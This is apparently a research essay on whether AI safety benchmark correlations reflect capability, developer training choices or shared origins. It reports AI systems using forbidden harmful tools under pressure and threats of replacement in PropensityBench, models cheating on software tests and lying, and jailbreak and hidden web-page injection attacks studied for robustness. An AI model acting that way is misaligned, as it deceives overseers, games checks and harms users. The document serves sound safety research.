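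Critics of safetywashing partly agree that capability improves safety. Ren and colleagues write that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents, and *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* describes the ideal as training techniques that tie as many safety properties as possible to capability. The two sides disagree about which properties already improve with capability and what adjusting for capability removes.

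### Over-adjustment, total effects and direct effects

Suppose that robustness training improves a model's general capability, and that capability makes the model more truthful. Each standard deviation of added robustness raises capability by 0.6 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of capability raises truthfulness by 0.7. Making a model more robust by one standard deviation then makes it more truthful by 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. Across many models, robustness and truthfulness correlate at 0.42, and their partial correlation controlling for capability is

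(0.42 − 0.6 × 0.7) / √((1 − 0.6²)(1 − 0.7²)) = 0 / 0.57 = 0

An analyst would be wrong to conclude from this 0 that robustness does nothing for truthfulness. Statisticians call the mistake over-adjustment, which means controlling for a variable through which part of the effect being studied occurs.

If capability were a confounder with effects of the same size, the correlations would be identical and the analyst would be right. Only an intervention can distinguish the two cases. Making models more robust would raise truthfulness by 0.42 in the chain but would have no effect on it under confounding.

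The total effect of robustness on truthfulness is everything that follows from making a model more robust, including what comes through capability. The direct effect is what would remain if capability stayed fixed. In a linear model like this one,

total effect = direct effect + (effect of robustness on capability × effect of capability on truthfulness)

In the example, the direct effect is 0 and the total effect is 0.42. If robustness had a direct effect of 0.2, the total would be 0.62, but a regression that controls for capability would estimate only the 0.2 and leave out two thirds of the benefit. To estimate the total effect, researchers can compare a copy of a model that has had robustness training with a copy that has not. To estimate the direct effect, they need to compare the robust copy with one that ordinary training has brought to the same capability. That second copy would gain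 0.42 from capability alone, so the remaining difference of 0.2 would be the direct effect.

Which effect matters depends on the decision. A developer choosing whether to train for robustness cares about the total effect. Someone who expects capability to rise anyway and wants to know what robustness training would add needs something closer to the direct effect.

Supporters of the over-adjustment argument can easily overlook one of its premises. Controlling for capability hides a synergy between safety properties only if safety training raises capability, which in turn improves other safety properties. Evidence that capability makes models more truthful doesn't establish this premise, because capability would have the same effect if it were only a confounder. Studies of larger models or longer reasoning can therefore show that capability improves safety properties, but not that safety properties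 improve one another.

### Following rules that conflict

Language models often receive instructions from several sources, and an instruction hierarchy ranks them. The developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) override any user request that conflicts with them. In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) tested whether models follow this order better when they reason (write out their thinking before answering). They compared the same models with reasoning off and on, so differences in training cannot explain any gap between the two. They then tried reminding the models that the system prompt takes precedence, and finally trained them to follow the hierarchy. The table gives scores on cases with a conflict, with scores on the general-knowledge test MMLU in brackets (all in per cent).

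| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | With reminder | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 18 (73) | 32 (77) | 34 (77) | 57 (78) |
| Qwen3-8B | 25 (76) | 35 (81) | 46 (81) | 63 (81) |
| Qwen3-14B | 29 (81) | 41 (84) | 48 (84) | 66 (84) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 43 (90) | 71 (90) | 91 (90) | 93 (90) |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 17 (44) | 20 (45) | 20 (49) | 38 (54) |

Consistent with this view, reasoning helped every model, and the larger Qwen models did better than the smaller ones in every column. But the model that gained the most from reasoning, 28 points, was the only one whose MMLU score hardly changed, and its score on a set of maths problems fell from 96% to 91%. A reminder of a few sentences then added another 20 points to the 28-point gain. This model was evidently able to follow the hierarchy but was not doing so.

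The training used 7,192 exercises with constraints that a program can check, such as writing only in lower case. The user's request conflicted with the system prompt in half of them, and none concerned safety. Yet when Zheng and colleagues put safety rules in the system prompt, Qwen3-8B's resistance to harmful jailbreak prompts was 22.8 percentage points better than with the strongest alternative they tried. They could not fully separate this gain from over-refusal, though the models' handling of harmless prompts worsened only slightly.

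This is evidence of a real synergy between following rules and resisting jailbreaks. Higher capability did not cause it, since Qwen3-8B's MMLU score went from 80.9% to 80.6%, and adjusting for capability would have barely changed the effect. The exception is Phi-4-mini-reasoning, whose MMLU score rose by about 5 points during the training. Higher capability may have caused part of that model's improvement, so adjusting for it could remove a real safety gain.

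OpenAI's models have also become better at following the company's rules. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) used 596 prompts to test compliance with the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. Compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 80% for o3, 82% for GPT-5 Instant and 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, which reasons before it answers. It then levelled off, at 84% for GPT-5.3 Instant and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

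These figures are weaker evidence than an on-off comparison because the models differ in training as well as capability. The Model Spec has also changed since OpenAI trained the older models, and the grader was GPT-5 Thinking, which had the highest score. The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking was widest, at almost 30 points, on the part of the Model Spec about doing the best work, where scores come close to measuring capability itself.

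A model must understand a rule to follow it, but understanding is often not enough. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, traced failures to three stages: identifying the instructions, resolving the conflict, and writing an answer that follows the resolution. Models that broke a rule could often detect the conflict when prompted to look for it. Adding a step that makes the model check for conflicts or violations cut rule-breaking by 81% to 99%, although the reduction for GPT-5.3 was only 45% when attackers adapted to the check. Models are worse at following instructions about the reasoning itself. In *ReasonIF* (2025), open reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 followed them less than 25% of the time, and less often still on harder tasks.

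### Recognising and resisting attacks

Larger models are not reliably harder to attack. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) turned models of very different sizes into classifiers, gave them no safety training, and attacked them with strings generated by the GCG algorithm. They counted an attack as successful only if the model had classified the text correctly beforehand, so that ordinary mistakes would not be counted as a lack of robustness. In classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the attack almost always succeeded against the smallest Pythia model, but less than 20% of the time against the largest, which has 12 billion parameters. In classifying spam, one model was easier to attack than another despite being more than 50 times larger. In a task about word length, size made no difference.

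The chat versions of Qwen2.5, however, had been through safety training, and the larger ones better resisted attacks that asked for harmful content. Howe and colleagues believe larger models learn more from each safety example. Their experiments support this, since larger models needed fewer examples of attacks, though more computing power, to become robust. If the researchers are right, capability multiplies the effect of safety training. A straight-line adjustment, which assumes that a given gain in capability adds the same amount of robustness to every model, would then be wrong for both trained and untrained models.

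Other work also finds limits to how much size improves robustness. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compared three sizes of a model that scores other models' answers. The middle one was generally the most robust, and an attack that inserts sentences succeeded more often as size increased. *FLUKE* (2025) altered the wording of maths problems, with no attacker involved, and found that size helped more with surface noise than with changes in meaning. From the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to the 405-billion-parameter version, the measured weakness to spelling changes fell from 10% to 2%, but the weakness to added negation fell only from 22% to 18%.

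Longer reasoning has given better results. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, let OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini think for longer, without training them against the attacks. In arithmetic tasks where an attacker tried to make the model give a wrong answer, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as thinking time grew. Instructions hidden in web pages also stopped working in most settings.

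They also tested forty human attackers, who did not know which of five reasoning levels they faced. The attackers needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference among the three middle levels. Attacks that had succeeded at other levels worked 36% of the time against the lowest level and 19% against the highest. With 80 such attacks per level, a rough 95% interval for this 17-point drop runs from 3 to 31 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

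Because the experiment changed only the amount of reasoning, it shows cause and effect, which a correlation across models cannot. It does not show that every kind of capability has the same effect. Zaremba and colleagues list four conditions for a safe response: the model can tell instructions from other text, safety rules exist, the model knows them, and it can apply them to unfamiliar cases. They claim that reasoning helps only with applying the rules. When an attacking model reworded requests to remove the harmful intent, extra reasoning made little difference, because it was no longer clear that an answer would break any rule.

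The benefit also depends on the model and the attacker. Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the benefit in smaller open models too, but longer reasoning made models less robust when attackers could see it. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps most in models that are already robust. Like the results of Howe and colleagues, this suggests that capability helps a model use earlier safety training but is a poor replacement for it.

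### Knowing how much to trust an answer

Stronger models often get better calibration scores, partly because of how researchers calculate those scores. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between a model's confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. GPT-5 scored 0.141 with low reasoning effort, 0.117 with standard effort and 0.121 with high effort. Within each generation, the larger model did better, most clearly in Google's Gemini 3.1 family, where Pro Preview scored 0.103 and Flash-Lite 0.367.

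But the Brier score also rewards accuracy. A perfectly calibrated model that is right half the time and always states 50% confidence scores 0.25. One that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% scores 0.09. The second model is more useful, but it is no better calibrated than the first. The improvements in *ConfidenceBench* are therefore real gains in forecast quality, but they may not be gains in calibration.

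*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) provides more direct evidence for the view. Reasoning models' stated confidence tracked their actual chance of being right more closely than other models' did, although all the models adjusted their confidence too little for the difficulty of the task.

Longer reasoning, on the other hand, can make a model overconfident. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, had models judge how confident experts are in statements about climate and health. Larger reasoning budgets consistently made calibration worse. Searching for evidence gave an accuracy of 89.3%, compared with 48.7% for reasoning models. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) examined questions that models got wrong however long they reasoned. Going from low to high reasoning raised calibration error by 7 percentage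 points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude. Because the models got all of these questions wrong, any added confidence counts as error. The increase therefore shows that they grew surer of their mistakes, but it doesn't establish that their calibration got worse overall.

Training can also cancel any benefit of size. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) studied distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher model, in Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. After a standard form of distillation, average confidence stayed close to 100% at every size. A modified method made confidence rise and fall with accuracy, and brought the calibration of an 8-billion-parameter model close to that of leading models.

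### Harmful choices by models that know the rule

Models that understand a rule and break it anyway are the hardest cases for this view. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models in simulated jobs in four areas: cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation, which covers acts such as an AI copying itself without permission. In each scenario, the model could try to finish its task with a safe tool, which always returned an error, or with a harmful one that its instructions explicitly warned against. Up to twelve messages then raised the pressure, for example by bringing a deadline closer or threatening to replace the model. The main measure was the share of scenarios in which a model used the harmful tool.

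The average rose from 18.6% without pressure to 46.9% under pressure, when individual models ranged from 10.5% for o3 to 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sehwag and colleagues compared safe behaviour with general quality, measured by LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) ratings, and found a correlation of only about 0.10. They conclude that capability is largely independent of the tendency to behave safely.

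Twelve models are too few to support that conclusion. By the usual approximation, the correlation's 95% interval is about −0.50 to 0.64, so there could be a substantial link in either direction. User votes are also an imperfect measure of capability; their capabilities correlation is 0.62 in Ren and colleagues' data. The researchers also made both tools easy to use so that competence would not affect the choice. The test therefore leaves out accidents that a more competent model would avoid.

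Another of their results is harder to reconcile with the view. When asked, the models said in more than 99% of cases that they were not allowed to use the harmful tool, so ignorance of the rule cannot explain why they used it so often. Whether they recognized the tool as harmful did play some part. When the researchers gave it an innocent name but kept the warning about its consequences, o4-mini's rate of use rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. o3's rate also rose, from 10.5% to 40.3%, though a defender of the view might expect stronger models to recognize the tool despite its new name.

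Greater capability has sometimes come with worse behaviour. *Alignment is not solved*, a post written from inside Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reports that early models trained with heavy reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) had new problems. Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on software tests, and o3 often lied. Later models were more capable and better aligned, but the post attributes much of the improvement in alignment to simple, targeted training.

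The view therefore fits best where an unsafe response is a mistake, such as a falsehood the model didn't know was false, a misread instruction or an attack it failed to spot. It only partly fits calibration, because a model can become more accurate and more overconfident at the same time. It does not fit sycophancy, which was worse in the more capable models that Ren and colleagues tested, or hazardous knowledge, where the danger comes from the model's competence. It also doesn't explain why a model would choose a tool it knows is forbidden.

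Whether a model chooses a harmful tool seems to depend more on its developer than on its strength. In *PropensityBench*, the four OpenAI models used the harmful tool 26% of the time on average and the three Gemini models 75%, and every OpenAI model used it less often than any Gemini model. Gemini 2.5 Pro used it more often than the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash (79% against 68%), while the larger of two Llama 3.1 models used it less often than the smaller (55% against 67%).

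## The view that developers' training choices explain the pattern

In *PropensityBench*, whether a model chose a harmful tool seemed to depend more on who had developed it than on how capable it was. This suggests a third explanation, that the links between safety scores come from developers' choices of training data, methods and teacher models. If some developers work on both robustness and truthfulness while others neglect both, their models' scores on the two will correlate, even among equally capable models and even if neither property affects the other.

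Models that share a training recipe are also not independent data points. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) ran 121 language models through 46 tests of safety, security and privacy. The top 20 includes five Qwen3.5 models, ranging from 4 billion to 122 billion parameters. All five scored between 98 and 100 out of 100 for resisting jailbreaks, but between 29 and 48 on two tests for toxic or otherwise harmful content, where every other model in the top 20 except Grok 4.1 scored above 85. Because the five models share a recipe, together they provide little more evidence than one would.

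In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard. Many of these models are fine-tuned versions, mixtures or compressed copies of a few base models. Treating them as independent makes results look more precise than they are and skews them towards the largest model families, a problem the researchers call pseudo-replication.

### Lost precision and false correlation

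The loss of precision can be large. Suppose that two safety scores are unrelated, but that models from the same developer resemble one another on both. If each developer has m models, and models from the same developer correlate at ρ₁ on the first score and ρ₂ on the second, then n models tell us about as much about the correlation between the scores as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ₁ρ₂)

independent ones would. With five models from each of eight developers, and a correlation of 0.6 on both scores, 40 models are worth 40/2.44, or about 16. If the analyst observes a correlation of 0.4 between the scores, its 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.6 for 40 independent models, but from about −0.1 to 0.7 for 16.

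Training recipes shared by a developer's models can also bias the correlation. For example, two developers might each release three models, all six equally capable. Developer A's models score 70, 72 and 74 on robustness and 80, 79 and 78 on truthfulness. Developer B's score 50, 52 and 54 on robustness and 60, 59 and 58 on truthfulness. The correlation is 0.97 across all six models but −1 within each developer's three. Controlling for capability does not change these correlations, because capability is the same for every model.

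A training choice that moves two properties in the same direction biases their correlation upward, and one that moves them in opposite directions biases it downward.

### Release date and safety budget

Release dates can inflate correlations between safety scores, as they do between capability benchmarks, because developers of newer models have had longer to learn how to train for safety. Controlling for a capability score removes only the part of this trend that is shared with capability. Better refusal data, for example, could make newer models safer without making them better at mathematics.

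But not every safety property improves over time. Deniz and colleagues compared successive generations in seven model families, and privacy scores fell by at least two points in five of them, although the overall score rose in four of those five. Pooling old and new models would therefore lower the correlation between privacy and the properties that improved. The largest fall, from 91.1 for GPT-4o to 69.4 for GPT-5, is hard to interpret because the newer model was actually GPT-5 mini, a smaller version.

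A developer's safety budget is the staff, data and computing power it devotes to safety. A larger budget will usually improve several properties at once, which creates a positive bias in the apparent links between them. But if developers have similar budgets and divide them differently, those that devote more to one property will devote less to another, and the bias will be negative.

The trade-off between refusal and over-refusal that Desai and colleagues found may come from a single decision about how strictly each developer trains its models to refuse. Deniz and colleagues found a similar correlation of −0.39 between resisting jailbreaks and avoiding over-refusal (95% interval −0.54 to −0.20). OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 91.9 for resisting jailbreaks and 72.4 for avoiding over-refusal, while Meta's Llama 3.3 70B scored 47.8 and 94.0.

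### Shared data, base weights and teacher models

Models from different developers can share a training recipe. Many developers train on preference data, which are judgements about which of two answers is better. If the judges preferred answers that were both honest and cautious, models trained on those data will tend to be more truthful and to refuse more harmful requests. In a sample that also includes models trained on other data, this biases the correlation between the two properties upward. If the judges preferred answers that were cautious but flattering, the models would be more resistant to harmful requests and less resistant to sycophancy, which would bias the correlation between those properties downward.

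Models built on the same base weights inherit the same strengths and weaknesses, so the sign of the bias depends on which traits they inherit. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) treats the base model as a common confounder. It models benchmark scores as mixtures of a few underlying capabilities and identifies causal links between those capabilities only after controlling for the base model.

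Deniz and colleagues tried to separate the effect of a model's size from that of its training. Qwen3.5's overall score, an average over nine areas, rose from 59.0 at 0.8 billion parameters to 73.4 at 4 billion, but only to 76.3 at 27 billion. They conclude that above about 4 billion parameters, a model's safety depends mainly on how its developer trained it. The levelling-off is partly a ceiling effect, though, since the 4-billion-parameter model already scored 98.6 for resisting jailbreaks.

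Models with the same architecture provide a better test. Deniz and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

| Score (higher is better) | Llama 3.1 8B | Version distilled from DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness to adversarial wording | 56.9 | 2.6 |
| Robustness to unfamiliar styles and typing errors | 79.4 | 10.0 |
| Safe responses to harmful requests | 96.6 | 73.4 |
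| Avoiding hallucination | 62.0 | 45.8 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 55.4 | 43.9 |
| Avoiding over-refusal | 90.3 | 89.2 |

The distilled version also did worse on code security, fairness and privacy, the three remaining areas. Including both versions in a sample would make all these properties look positively linked, even if none of them affects another. The effect also depends on the distillation method. On Qwen2.5 14B, the method behind the Cogito models improved robustness to adversarial wording, while distillation from DeepSeek-R1 left it at 7.9.

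Deniz and colleagues attribute the collapse to the distilled model's training, which consisted only of reproducing text its teacher had written. Such training minimises −log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability the student gives to the teacher's answer y after the prompt x. This loss is lowest when the probability is 1, so the student can come to assign nearly all its probability to one exact continuation, and a small change to the prompt may then change its answer. A second stage, in which the student writes its own answers and learns from the teacher's probabilities for them, would counteract this, but they say these distilled models skipped it.

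The figure of 2.6 probably overstates the loss of robustness. The model must choose between two or three labels on this test, so random guessing would score about 47. A score of 2.6 most likely means the model seldom gave a usable answer. Deniz and colleagues cut off responses at 2,048 tokens, and a model that reasons at length may not have finished by then. The limit can't be the whole explanation, because a Qwen3 8B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 65.6 under the same limit. That result also counts against the proposed mechanism, unless the Qwen3 model's training differed in some important way.

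They also compared how the models represent 50 adversarial prompts internally, using a similarity measure that is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. Llama's similarity averaged 0.09 with its DeepSeek-R1 version and 0.83 with its Cogito version. Distillation from DeepSeek-R1 clearly changed the model a great deal, but the researchers measured the representation at the end of the prompt, where it would also differ if one model was about to start reasoning and the other to answer.

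### Shared mistakes

Models from different developers make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. Among 349 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 71 models on another leaderboard, HELM, the figures were 60% and 33%.

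In a regression, agreement on the first leaderboard was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company, and another 7.6 points higher for models with the same architecture. On HELM, sharing a company added only 2.2 points, while agreement rose by 13.5 points when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Errors therefore converge because of capability as well as shared origins, so this evidence also partly supports the capability view.

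Random choice is a weak baseline for agreement between models, since almost any model is likely to choose some of the same wrong answers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) therefore estimates how often other models choose the same wrong answer to each question and counts only agreement beyond that rate.

They then asked whether models that write alike also fail alike. They collected 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and ran them through a compression program, which shortens text by exploiting repeated patterns. If two answers compress much better together than separately, they share patterns. To exclude similarity that only reflects how often each character occurs, they repeated the measurement with the characters shuffled and removed the part of the original result that they could predict from the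 shuffled text.

Pairs of models that wrote less alike failed together less often on ten benchmarks, including TruthfulQA. The average partial rank correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122), after controlling for capability and for similarity in the answers' meaning. Something besides capability therefore makes some models fail alike. Shared training data or teacher models are plausible causes, but the study does not identify the cause.

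Shared mistakes can also distort grading, because a model acting as a judge will accept a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated weaker models, especially those from their own company. If one judge grades two safety tests, models from the same company may score too high on both, which biases the correlation upwards. This problem seems small in the data of Deniz and colleagues. Their scores hardly changed when they replaced their main judge, gpt-oss-120b, with Gemma 3 27B (the two sets correlated at 0.985).

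### Training for the test

Developers often prepare models for the kinds of question that benchmarks ask. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish this from cheating, in which a model sees the actual test questions. For example, a developer might rewrite some of its training text as questions and answers. They tested 56 base models and fitted the equation

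accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where C is training compute, c is the point at which scores start to rise above chance, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models at equal compute. It was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

The researchers then gave every model the same additional training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The older models caught up, and θ was no longer significantly different from zero. When the researchers gave this training only to copies of the older models, a similar gap opened between the copies and the originals. Newer models also had no clear advantage on the benchmarks ARC and HellaSwag until the researchers rewrote the questions in MMLU's multiple-choice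 format.

Training a model on a question format raises its scores on every benchmark that uses that format, which inflates the correlations between those benchmarks. This matters for *Safetywashing*, which relies heavily on multiple-choice tests. Some models in that study probably had more of this training than others, since Qwen 1.5's developer included instruction data in its initial training. Developers' choices therefore affect even the results from base models.

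Developers can tune models to safety benchmarks in the same way. This would make scores on popular safety benchmarks rise together but do little for scores on benchmarks that developers ignore. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend fine-tuning all models on the same data before comparing them. In their data, this moved models by an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking, and moved one model by 21 places. The method requires suitable training data and permission to fine-tune the models. On a safety benchmark, it might also change the property that the benchmark is meant to measure.

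### A developer-linked dimension in benchmark scores

Developers' priorities may also be visible in capability scores. Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis on benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight results. The first component accounted for about half the variance and gave every benchmark listed a positive weight, as a measure of general capability should. The second was barely larger than expected from random data.

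This second component gives positive weights to tests of computer use and office work, such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35). It gives negative weights to a test of video understanding (−0.35) and the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26). The five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI calls the component "Claudiness" and suspects that Anthropic gives its models this profile on purpose.

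If this view is right, developers' priorities create correlations that remain after an analyst removes general capability. Scores on benchmarks with positive weights, such as The Agent Company and OSWorld, would still rise together, and both would appear to trade off against advanced mathematics. Safety properties could follow the same pattern if different developers emphasised different sets of them.

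Epoch AI uses this result to contrast two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise that ability. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but developers improve them all at once because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. If safety properties were contingent, they would rise together only while developers kept working on each one, and extra work on robustness would not improve truthfulness.

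Claudiness is weak evidence for the contingent world, as Epoch AI acknowledges. Many of the underlying scores are also estimates, because Epoch AI filled in missing scores using the five most similar models. A better test would be whether scores on an unusual new benchmark also correlate with general capability. But nobody outside the developers knows what would be unusual for these models, and benchmarks on which the best models do badly attract more attention.

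### Adjusting for developers and families

One remedy is to compare models only with others from the same developer. In a regression, this means adding developer fixed effects, a separate constant for each developer:

truthfulness = β × robustness + γ × capability + period effect + developer effect + error

The developer and period effects absorb the average differences between developers and between release dates. In the example of developers A and B, this adjustment would reveal the negative relation within each developer. Developers with only one model would contribute nothing to the estimate of β.

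Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used this method to explain the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Developer effects accounted for 14% to 34% of the variation, depending on which models the analysis included, and training compute accounted for 32% across the full set. Among models from the same company and period, those at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. A single constant per developer therefore misses much of the difference between training recipes.

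Hardy and colleagues used random effects, which treat groups of models as draws from a wider population and can handle several overlapping groupings at once. Metadata about who contributed a model explained about 9% of the variance in scores, compared with about 40% for differences linked to size. The contributor category is an imperfect stand-in for training recipes because it also reflects how well people documented their models. Hardy and colleagues still found a very stable effect of size on the general factor after accounting for these groupings, with a reliability of 0.97 out of 1. This makes it unlikely that the general capability factor is only a by-product of who trained the models.

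Neither study measures how much developers matter for safety scores. Developers could account for a larger share of the variation in those scores, given the gap between OpenAI's and Google's models in *PropensityBench*.

To get a more accurate margin of error, analysts can draw developers at random with replacement, keep all the models from each one drawn, recompute the correlation, and repeat this thousands of times. The spread of the results then accounts for the resemblance between related models. Tieman and Markou applied the same principle when they resampled their 38 models instead of the 703 pairs those models form. Resampling corrects the margin of error but not the bias, so analysts still need fixed effects. A third check is to leave out one developer at a time. If a correlation disappears without Anthropic's models, for example, it may reflect Anthropic's training choices more than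 a general link between the two properties.

All these methods require knowing which models are related, and *LLM DNA* notes that links through fine-tuning and distillation are often undocumented. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, but the researchers knew of no public statement linking the two. Analysts can infer some of these relationships from what models write. In *PhyloLM*, Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2025) used the outputs of 111 open and 45 closed models to build family trees that matched known relationships well.

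The small number of developers sets a harder limit. Mertens and colleagues could estimate separate effects for only ten companies and put the rest into three groups by size. With eight developers, as in *Safetywashing*, a correlation between developers' average scores must exceed about 0.71 to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level. Resampling developers is also unreliable, because each draw leaves out nearly three of the eight on average, and leaving out one large developer may remove a third of the models. More releases from the same companies would make comparisons within each developer more precise but would add little to comparisons between them. Experiments that change one training step in a single model avoid this limit because they do not depend on differences between developers.

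## Accuracy on the line and effective robustness as a model for adjusted safety scores

Researchers in image recognition met the same problem several years earlier. When a classifier trained in a new way scored higher on distorted or unusual images, they would conclude that the method had made it more robust. But classifiers that are better at ordinary images usually do better on unusual ones too. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, called ordinary accuracy a confounder and proposed adjusting for it when measuring robustness. Their method can be a model for adjusting safety scores for capability.

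### One line for many classifiers

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. Most conditions involved a distribution shift, meaning that the test data differed from the training data. Synthetic shifts alter existing pictures, for example by adding blur or noise. Natural shifts use unaltered pictures from another source, such as ImageNetV2, a newer test set built by following ImageNet's original procedure.

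All 78 standard models, trained on the usual ImageNet training set without special work on robustness, did worse on ImageNetV2 than on the original test. But their accuracy on the original test predicted their accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. The share of the variation that a fitted line accounts for, r², rounded to 1.00. It was 0.95 for ObjectNet, a collection of objects in varied scenes, and 0.83 for a set of video frames whose categories matched ImageNet's less well.

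Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, extended the test to more than 3,000 trained models and to tasks beyond ImageNet.

| Ordinary test | Shifted test | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | CIFAR-10.2, a second collection of the same kind | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same categories from another source | 949 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
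| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in new places, models pretrained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in new places, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

Both studies transformed accuracy before plotting it. Taori and colleagues used the logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the accuracy as a fraction. Miller and colleagues mostly used the probit, a similar curve based on the normal distribution. On a plain percentage scale, a straight line would eventually predict accuracy above 100%, and a step from 50% to 51% would count as much as one from 98% to 99%, even though the second halves the error rate. On the logit scale, the first step has a length of 0.04 and the second 0.70. Miller and colleagues found that the lines fitted much better after either transformation.

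In "Accuracy on the Line", training a model on between 1% and 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images, stopping its training early, or changing its size moved it along the line but not off it (R² = 0.99 in each case). This is better evidence than a correlation between finished models because it shows what happens when somebody raises ordinary accuracy.

### Why a line can appear

Miller and colleagues describe a simple setting in which a line has to appear. Two classes of points lie around the centres μ and −μ in a space with d dimensions, with the same random spread σ in every direction. A linear classifier that looks along a direction θ of length 1 has an accuracy of Φ(θ·μ / σ), where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. The shift then multiplies the centres by α, moves them a distance β in a random direction Δ, and multiplies the spread by γ. The probit is the inverse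 of Φ, so

probit(shifted accuracy) = (α/γ) × probit(ordinary accuracy) + β(θ·Δ) / (γσ)

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given θ. The last term is therefore close to 0, and every classifier lies near one line with slope α/γ.

The argument requires θ and Δ to be independent. An attacker who knows the classifier can choose the Δ that lowers its accuracy most, and pretraining on other data may teach a model something about Δ. Either can move a model off the line. The spread must also change by the same factor in every direction. Miller and colleagues checked this by adding noise to CIFAR-10 images. Noise equal in all directions gave an R² of 0.44, while noise with the same pattern of variation as the images gave 0.93.

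### Effective and relative robustness

Taori and colleagues define effective robustness as performance under a shift beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts:

effective robustness = shifted accuracy − shifted accuracy predicted from ordinary accuracy

The prediction comes from a line fitted to the standard models only. Suppose that line is

logit(shifted) = logit(ordinary) − 1

A model with 80% ordinary accuracy has a logit of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386. Subtracting 1 gives 0.386, and converting back gives 1 / (1 + e^−0.386), or about 59.5%. If the model scores 66% under the shift, its effective robustness is 6.5 percentage points.

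A model can have higher accuracy under a distribution shift than another model but lower effective robustness. Taori and colleagues compare a model that falls from 80% to 75% with one that falls from 90% to 76%. The second has the higher shifted accuracy, but the line above predicts 76.8% for it, so its effective robustness is −0.8 points, compared with 15.5 points for the first.

Effective robustness can also rise when a model gets worse. Miller and colleagues point out that mixing a classifier's answers with random guesses moves it above the line. If we replace half the answers of the model that scores 80% and 59.5% with guesses among so many categories that a guess is almost never right, its scores fall to 40% and 29.8%. The line predicts only 19.7% for a model with 40% ordinary accuracy, so the model appears to have gained 10 points of effective robustness.

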